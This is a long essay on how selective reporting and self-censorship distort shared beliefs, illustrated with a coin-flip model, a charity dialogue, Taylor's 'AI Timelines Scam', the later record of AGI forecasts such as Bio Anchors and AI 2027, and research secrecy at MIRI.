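Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and a listener starts by thinking both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A head is twice as likely from the heads-biased coin as from the other, so each head the listener learns about doubles the odds of a heads bias, and each tail halves them.

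If the reporter had settled on those three flips before seeing any results, the listener has learned about three heads and nothing else:

- Odds: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1
- Probability of a heads bias: 8/9 ≈ 0.89

If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails:

- Odds: 2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1 to 16
- Probability of a heads bias: 1/17 ≈ 0.06

The reporter's words are the same and true in both cases. A listener who knows how the reporter chooses what to report will reach the right answer either way, but one who wrongly assumes the reporter is impartial will be 89 per cent confident when they should be only 6 per cent confident. With enough flips, a selective reporter can support almost any conclusion, because even a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will produce about 100 tails in ten thousand flips. Donors who hear about a charity's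 successes without knowing that its critics keep quiet are in the same position as the mistaken listener.

Davis also tried to estimate the damage when people suppress only some of the evidence. He imagined nine equally relevant facts, three that suit a Green party, three that suit a Blue party and three that suit neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones risks punishment. He scored each discussion by its entropy, which here measures how evenly people spread their attention over the facts. A discussion that covers all nine equally scores log₂ 9, or about 3.17, and one that leaves out every Blue fact scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58. Honest people who respect the limit score about 3.03, because they mention different Blue facts, so all three get some attention.

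Davis warned readers to be sceptical of these invented assumptions. In the model, mild self-censorship appears to lower the score only modestly. But with objections like Quinn's, everyone who accepts one drops the same fact. If eight facts get equal attention and the ninth gets none, the score is log₂ 8 = 3, slightly worse than when everybody respects the limit on Blue facts. As a partial remedy, Davis suggested that people who filter their evidence tell others how they do it, where they can do so without inviting punishment.

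Commenters also objected to Taylor's terminology, because the logical fallacy concerns whether a claim is true, while Quinn is talking about whether to say it. Taylor agreed that she was using the term more broadly, but argued that if people discourage one another from saying X, "the discourse goes on believing not-X", so the conversation as a whole commits the fallacy even if no individual does. When someone objected that only people have beliefs, Taylor replied that she meant the claims in the transcript of a conversation, as when mathematicians write up what they have established so far. Her defence works for the puppy example, because the charity has already published the figure of 2,170 and silence leaves it uncorrected. If nobody has asserted not-X, however, suppressing X makes the transcript incomplete but doesn't introduce an error.

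### When the harm is real

Kaufman thought the puppy example was a poor test because publishing Carter's figure does good. It encourages people to care whether charities work, and it might stop an evaluator from recommending this charity over better ones. Readers who side with Carter may therefore be reacting to an easy case. Kaufman proposed a harder one, in which Carter has run a small study of a new infant vaccine and found more autism in the group that received it. If other researchers repeat the study, either they will confirm the result and the developers will abandon the vaccine, or they will find out what went wrong. But if Carter goes to the newspapers, they may announce that scientists finally admit vaccines cause autism. Parents will then refuse unrelated vaccines, and people will die of measles. Kaufman wanted Carter to tell other researchers and the regulator, but not the mainstream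 media.

Taylor replied that she had never argued for telling everyone everything. She added that such a study would be some evidence that vaccines cause autism, so Carter should take it into account before working out what harm the news would do. She thought Carter might well then conclude that the result was a fluke and share it only with other researchers. The two therefore agreed on what Carter should do. Updating first makes little difference here, because one small study should hardly change a belief based on a great deal of research, but it matters a lot for Quinn, whose belief rests on the staff seeming nice.

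One commenter raised a more extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Taylor's allowance for private discretion would let Szilard keep this secret, but it gives a colleague much less help if Szilard wants to publish. The colleague could ask to discuss the danger, but Szilard could decline, and rules set in advance are least likely to cover a discovery that nobody expected.

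Another commenter wished that Quinn had asked about uncertainty. The commenter thought Carter should go ahead if he is 90 per cent sure that the charity is incompetent and dishonest, but that the decision is difficult at 55 per cent, because an accusation could do lasting damage to an innocent charity. The commenter suggested that Carter might first consult close friends, ask the charity to explain itself, or publicly ask whether anyone can make sense of its figures. Taylor's rule allows all of this, since Carter would be deciding for himself. Carter had also already hedged by naming his sources and saying "if what they say and my corresponding calculations are right". The objection is a good reason to separate the number from the charge of dishonesty, which needs more evidence. It doesn't support Quinn's position, because Quinn wanted Carter to keep quiet whether or not the number was right.

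One reader agreed with the argument about being misled by others, and summarised it as the claim that if people suppress the evidence against X, belief in X is unreliable and so can't justify the suppression. A second reader said that, by this logic, Europeans could not appeal to the fact of the Holocaust to defend the laws that make denying it a crime in parts of Europe. This reader opposed those laws but thought the logic was wrong somewhere. Historians had established the facts before any such restrictions, some people knew them from experience, and no new experiment could overturn them.

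The first reader conceded that strong unfiltered evidence can justify suppression, but added that people who grow up under suppression may never see unfiltered evidence, so fewer and fewer voters could justify the law. Even this claim is too strong for this example, because people in a country with such a law can read historians in countries without one. Taylor's argument is strongest when the same people control nearly all the information about a subject, as the staff and friends of a small charity may.

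### Speaking to a large audience

Kaufman thought that friends and colleagues share enough context to talk freely, and that they need somewhere to do so without worrying about the effects of what they say. He thought people should be more careful with some topics when addressing a large audience, but that most writers could publish nearly anything if they made it "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal".

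The commenter who had asked for private spaces to think in gave a similar reason, which was that onlookers rarely follow a complicated argument and repeat a simpler version of it to their friends. The commenter said they would never lie, or hide a real drawback of a policy they supported, but would often ask to continue a conversation in private. Taylor answered that such a request "doesn't argue for any object-level position", meaning it has no bearing on the claim in dispute, and the commenter entirely agreed. Davis, by contrast, argued that a larger audience will include more people who know things the writer doesn't, so the writer is less justified in managing their conclusions.

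Another participant in that thread thought that advanced AI, if it was coming, made efforts to stop global warming much less valuable. He was willing never to say so, because many people would respond by rejecting the idea of advanced AI, and he cared more that they were right about AI. Davis called this a marketing algorithm, since it would work equally well for selling Coke to people loyal to Pepsi. He also asked, sarcastically, whether the plan was to solve AI alignment by lobbying Congress. A reader answered in 2024 that lobbying Congress was now part of the plan. So public opinion mattered more than Davis had assumed, which strengthens the reason for caution but also makes misleading people more harmful.

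In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidmanheim (2026) questioned whether such caution works, arguing that hardly anyone can predict the effects of speech well enough to steer public opinion. The Overton window is the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme. To shift it deliberately, a speaker would have to foresee who will repeat a statement, how opponents will recast it, and how they will all react to one another. His main example is the effective altruism movement, many of whose members toned down their public warnings about AI for years in order to seem respectable. When advances in AI made the public intensely interested anyway, the movement's stated views were weaker than its private ones. He also cited the 2020 slogan "Defund the Police". Activists hoped that an extreme demand would make moderate reforms look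 reasonable, but Republicans linked every Democrat to the slogan, and the association hurt the moderate reforms.

Davidmanheim also warned against tidy after-the-fact explanations of how opinion shifted, though his own examples may have the same flaw. He acknowledged that strategy can succeed when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and feedback comes quickly. Quinn's prediction that the charity will lose donations meets those conditions fairly well, but his claim that more puppies will drown does not, because it depends on what donors do with the money instead.

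Unpredictability also counts against confident forecasts that candour will help, so it can't by itself show that people should speak. Davidmanheim argued for candour on the separate ground that people who say what they think find out where they are wrong. For those who would rather not say, he recommended openly declining to discuss the subject. This resembles Davis's advice to disclose the filter and leaves room for the discretion Taylor allows.

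### Who could set the rules

People who want Taylor's rule still have to get others to follow it. In another essay from July 2019, she described how the opposite custom could arise without anyone planning it. In her example, a gullible king gives more land and money to the regions that report the best results, so his vassals start to exaggerate. They also disparage one another's regions, until they see that they would do better to form alliances and promise to say only good things about their allies. Any vassal who then tells the truth loses resources and friends.

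Taylor (2019), in *Truth-telling is aggression in zero-sum frames*, added that people who see life as a contest will take unusual candour as an attack on somebody. She concluded that a group which normally lies will almost never become truthful unless some members deliberately organise the change. A LessWrong reader doubted this explanation, using her example of a waiter who is embarrassed to work at a restaurant. Embarrassed waiters have no reason to admit it, because it suggests that they can't find anything better. Waiters who aren't embarrassed gain nothing by saying they are proud of the job, since the embarrassed ones could say the same. So everyone keeps quiet, even though nobody regards candour as aggression. If that is right, changing how people think about honesty won't be enough while being honest still puts them at a disadvantage.

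The commenter who wanted private spaces doubted that anyone can choose the rules of public argument. Taylor replied that people clearly have some influence over norms, and that LessWrong was small enough for a few persuasive posts to change its habits or convince its moderators. Another participant estimated that good norms were quite achievable among 100 people and perhaps ten times harder among 1,000, but added that anything on the open internet can reach millions who have never heard of those norms. It is also easier to control what members say than how outsiders interpret it. A forum could therefore adopt Taylor's rule internally and still be unable to protect a member whose remark is reported in a newspaper.

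A LessWrong moderator who had become more sympathetic to Davis's demands for candour asked him what people should do differently. The moderator worried that challenging misleading statements might teach members to say nothing, because others notice a bad comment more easily than a missing one. Davis declined to offer a policy, saying that he didn't run anything. He hoped that people who were good at honest discussion would seek each other out and that newcomers would copy them. The moderator thought this insufficient, since ideas also spread for reasons other than being true.

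Another proposal was to build a "citadel of truth", where nobody could object to a statement because of its effects outside. Its proposer wanted it to be online and separate from any existing community, and would have banned discussion of whether local organisations deserved money. The moderator replied that this avoided the problem, because people needed to speak frankly in places that already had local politics. The citadel would have excluded Carter's claim about the 138 puppies, along with much of Taylor and Hoffman's criticism of organisations whose staff and donors read the same forum.

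## Two cases: AI timelines and secrecy at MIRI

In *The AI Timelines Scam*, Taylor turned from invented charities to real forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and people with short timelines expect it soon. In 2019 Taylor thought the technical arguments for short timelines were poor, so she offered a social explanation of why people believed AGI was near. Two years later she described what it had been like to doubt short timelines at MIRI.

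### Why near predictions pay

Part of her explanation is that a project leader who wants a large grant has to promise a large result, and AI that arrives soon justifies more spending than AI that arrives in a century. Her example was the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years, and by 2019 they had not. Fear of rivals also helps justify spending. When Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, Americans cited it as a reason to spend more on AI at home. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals.

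Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their promises in the 1960s. She saw the same hostility in the Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not reason. An organisation can also say that AGI is near but that its reasons must stay secret, because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders can't check this, and an organisation with no good reasons could benefit just as much from saying the same thing. To show that these pressures affected more than a small circle, she cited a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

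Taylor was describing pressures on forecasters, not refuting the technical case for short timelines, although she admitted that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had thought that case had merit. She denied arguing that the truth must be the opposite of whatever businesses believe. She also did not claim that forecasters knew they were wrong. As a comparison, she said she knew that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme but not how conscious he was of lying.

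### Biases on one side only

Scott Alexander's main objection, apart from the word "scam", was that Taylor had listed biases in only one direction. He thought somebody could write an equally compelling essay about biases towards long timelines, or about Democrats or Republicans. Since people could produce such evidence whether or not their claim was true, he saw no reason to update on the essay. He suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing, which would have tested for bias in both directions.

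Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay on the other side without lying. She added that courts don't dismiss a case because someone could argue the opposite. But a court hears both sides before it decides, and Taylor had argued only one. Her stronger point was that finding a new pressure towards short timelines is informative even if pressures towards long ones also exist. Such a finding is a reason to trust short forecasts somewhat less, but it doesn't show which way forecasts lean overall.

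Alexander also noted that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked in non-profits, not businesses. Another commenter thought this supported Taylor's argument, because universities and think tanks sell advice, and a technology with great opportunities and great risks helps them sell it.

Other objectors knew the AI field and thought Taylor had misjudged opinion within it. Paul Christiano thought her evidence was weak and offered to bet against the survey. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, wrote that long timelines were the dominant view and that researchers associated short ones with hype. She said many feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", earlier periods when disappointed funders withdrew. She linked to sceptical statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks, eminent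 researchers who apparently did not consider it dangerous to express doubt.

Of Taylor's examples, the one about Marcus was weakened most by the comments on her essay. Marcus had quoted Bengio saying that deep learning needed extending to do things like reasoning, and had added that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Taylor quoted a critical reply from Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher. Lipton commented that he agreed with much of her essay but that she had taken him slightly out of context. She had presented him as helping to silence a sceptic, but he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor apologised and added a note linking to his explanation.

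### When believers have reason to keep quiet

Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator who then worked at MIRI, worried that the argument was unfair to people who could not answer it. In his example, Alice avoids discussing biological weapons in public because terrorists might take an interest. Somebody who thinks her fears are overblown publishes an essay saying that such weapons are very hard to make. Alice could refute it by explaining how to make them, but she would rather leave the public wrongly reassured. If people with short timelines are in Alice's position, they stay silent while sceptics publish, so readers see only the sceptics' arguments.

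There is some evidence that this happened. In 2025 Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked readers to check his view that the Open Philanthropy Project had held badly founded timelines and let them control its funding. A commenter on the post recalled a private talk given in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that candour would convince others that AI was worth getting into without convincing them that it was dangerous. The account rests on one person's memory, and nobody has named the speakers. If this account is accurate, it confirms Taylor's complaint that outsiders could not examine the reasons, but the secrecy made short timelines look less respectable in public than they were in private,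 which is the reverse of the distortion she described.

Taylor suggested that two people who disagree look for an arbiter they both trust, since she did not think there was anyone whom everybody trusted. The arbiter would hear the secret reasons and report whether they are good. This would work best for a narrow technical claim, such as whether a new method does what its inventors say. An arbiter on AI timelines would need to know the field well, and anyone who does probably already has colleagues, funders and opinions in it.

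Another commenter proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities for each date and say roughly how much rests on reasons they won't share and how much on general trends. A sceptic could then discount the secret part. But even a conclusion published without its reasons may reveal something. One participant gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified by savings that did not add up. The Soviets concluded that it must have a secret use and built a copy. There was no such use, but if there had been, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew.

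### How the forecasts turned out

Taylor's essay relied on the premise that deep learning could not reason. In the comments she asked why, if everyone knew this, it was not a reason to doubt short timelines and to think that many believers had been duped. By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Developers had to add a great deal to the deep learning of 2019, as a defender of Marcus could point out, such as training models to work through long chains of steps before answering. These additions run on large neural networks and took only a few years to develop, so the need for them did not show that AGI was far away.

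A commenter who had shared some of Taylor's doubts in 2019 returned to the thread six years later to say they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. The commenter now thought AI's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

The forecasts have not yet been proved right or wrong. The executives' ten years run until 2029. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalls that a prominent researcher was persuading people in early 2017 that AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, a window that closes in 2032. Both forecasts now look far more reasonable than she thought. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough at AI research that a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.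 They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. At first, the forecast looked too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI causing most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speed-up the scenario had predicted for five months later.

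Unlike the organisation in Taylor's essay, these forecasters publish their reasoning, so critics can attack each step. They also give reasons for caution. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and some of the group's extrapolations use AI companies' own figures or employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Taylor's question about incentives still applies to those inputs, because a company that sells AI has a motive to report large gains.

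Christiano's position has also changed. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told an interviewer in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

Taylor seems to have remained sceptical at least until October 2025, when she, Davis and a friend met Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the community. Metz asked for the probability that AI would kill him that day. In the transcript that Davis published, Taylor proposes a rough calculation that assumes superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will arrive at a random time in the next 100 years. The chance that it arrives on any given day is then about 1 in 36,500, which she would multiply by the chance that it kills people, "arguably high". Taken literally, the assumption implies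 only about a 2 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027. She said that it was "not exactly right, but whatever", so it is more an illustration than a forecast.

She was more definite about *AI 2027*, which she found very hard to take seriously. It has two endings, one where developers race ahead and everyone dies and one where they slow down by a few years and humanity survives. Taylor thought it implausible that such a short delay would make so much difference, and called the contrast propaganda. Her objection is a fair challenge to the scenario's advice, but it doesn't address the dates, and she gave Metz no technical argument against them. She thought researchers should study the AI systems of the time empirically, and considered the general argument for danger stronger for future methods that nobody could yet describe.

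### Which way the pressures pushed

Taylor's technical premise was wrong, but that doesn't show that incentives had no effect on forecasts, because people can believe a correct forecast for bad reasons. It does weaken her claim that incentives pushed forecasts toward earlier dates, since a field under strong pressure to predict AGI too soon should have produced forecasts that were mostly too early.

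The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s predicted too late a date for AGI. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers would be able to afford it. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with predicting the growth of AI spending well, but says that its central date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

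The calculation is easiest to follow in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then:

- Years to AGI = log(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's range of possibilities covered about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crossing the whole range takes about 22 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as the forecast implied. A later analysis found growth by a factor of 10.7 a year, which shortens the time to about 12 years. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a central date of 2043, which becomes 2030 with the observed growth rates.

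Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, the improvement in how efficiently researchers use computation. Cotra assumed about 30 per cent a year, but it turned out to be about 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on one study, in which the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She lowered this figure because she expected slower progress on a broader task. On a logarithmic scale, the study accounts for about 70 per cent of the error and her adjustment for the rest.

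A reader suggested to Alexander that social pressure had decided Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that she would have changed some other number if algorithmic progress had made the answer too startling. Alexander had considered this and come to think it less likely, because hers was the only suitable study available and even rounding it up would have given a date much too late. The reader replied that when Cotra later shortened her timelines to 2040, she made about five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So the model had enough adjustable parts to give an earlier date. The reader did not accuse her of deliberate deception, and admitted that the hypothesis was worryingly hard to disprove.

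*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* drew a harsher comment, that any bureaucracy can have someone write a 169-page report and "very sincerely" reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. This is Taylor's mechanism working in the opposite direction. A start-up gains from promising AGI soon, but a large foundation that wanted universities and governments to take it seriously had reason to avoid sounding like a cult. The size and direction of Cotra's error fit that explanation and an honest mistake based on thin data equally well. She was open about having spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which makes the honest mistake somewhat more likely.

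Alexander also has a stake in the question, since he helped write *AI 2027* and benefits if short timelines look sensible, but the growth rates he cites come from later measurements that others can check. While Taylor had worked somewhere with pressure to shorten timelines, these growth rates and Krakovna's description of the field suggest that in the institutions with the most prestige and money, the pressure was at least as likely to lengthen timelines as to shorten them.

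### Secrecy inside MIRI

Taylor says in the 2021 essay that AI timelines shortened among the leaders of MIRI and CFAR in 2017. One person noticed that his estimate kept getting shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. This can be sound reasoning, because someone who can predict which way new evidence will change their estimate should change it now. But if he was predicting his friends' opinions, the same reasoning can spread a fashion.

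MIRI then became very secretive about its research. Taylor and other researchers learned not to ask each other about their work, because a colleague on a secret project might have to reveal that the project existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. MIRI acknowledged the general policy in its 2018 research update, saying it would keep most new results private by default.

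The rule about questions makes sense as a way to protect secrets, because if people answer freely about ordinary projects and refuse to talk about secret ones, each refusal reveals that a project is secret. But the rule meant that researchers could not judge whether their colleagues' work supported the organisation's view that AGI was near. Taylor disagreed with that view and says that people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. They told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract and without describing any new algorithm.

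People also discouraged her from writing a blog post that estimated when AI would be developed. They argued that a real conversation among rationalists about timelines would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. Engineers can learn little about how to build anything from a forecast based on public trends, so the danger would have to come from the attention it attracted. People had the same worry at the 2018 talk. It is reasonable for a forecast that AGI is imminent, but much weaker for a sceptic's post, which would give investors a reason to wait.

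The restriction worked through advice and disapproval, and Taylor was not pressed to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She found that the restriction itself was hard to discuss as a result. Hiring may have reinforced it. Taylor thought MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had been someone who trusted her own judgement over an organisation's account. An institute founded to deal with AI risk will also attract people who already think the risk is urgent, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence of that urgency than it looks.

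Someone Taylor was working with had been discussing the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including that of leaders at MIRI and CFAR. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, objected that this was causing a person at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood Salamon to be worried that the community would stop agreeing on who its leaders were and would then find it harder to act. Taylor also includes a different explanation that Salamon gave years later, that she had been worried about bias because the comments selectively lowered people's opinions and did not raise them.

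If Salamon was protecting agreement on a leader, she was objecting to criticism because of its effects, much as Quinn does in the puppy dialogue. If she was worried about one-sided comments, she was applying the community's own rules about evidence, and her complaint resembles Alexander's about the timelines essay. No recording or message shows which she meant, and both accounts rely on years-old memories.

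### The comparison with Leverage Research

Taylor wrote the essay after Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, published a critical account of the organisation. Leverage studied psychology and was socially close to the rationalists. Another writer had said that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things. Taylor disagreed and said that most of what people considered bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She did not want to argue about which was worse. She also resisted the word "cult", because ordinary companies can harm their employees too and people often call normal start-ups cults.

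MIRI and CFAR staff replied that the comparison was misleading because Taylor followed the order of Curzi's account and matched each point with her own experience, which encouraged readers to carry over the severity of one case to the other. The staff also objected that she treated MIRI and CFAR as a single thing, although one did technical research and the other ran workshops. Taylor is a good witness to the rule against asking about projects, since it was a MIRI policy and she worked under it, but the rule is not evidence of how CFAR treated the people who came to its workshops. Taylor conceded part of this when she wrote that responsibility was easier to assign at Leverage, which had a clearer line between insiders and outsiders.

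As in the dispute over lying, Taylor wanted a full account without punishment. She called for restorative justice, which tries to repair the damage, rather than retributive justice, because many people, herself included, had contributed to the problem and kept quiet about it. For a full account, people must be free to describe what they saw. Former colleagues who had promised to keep their research private could confirm that the secrecy rules existed but could not show outsiders whether the research had needed them.
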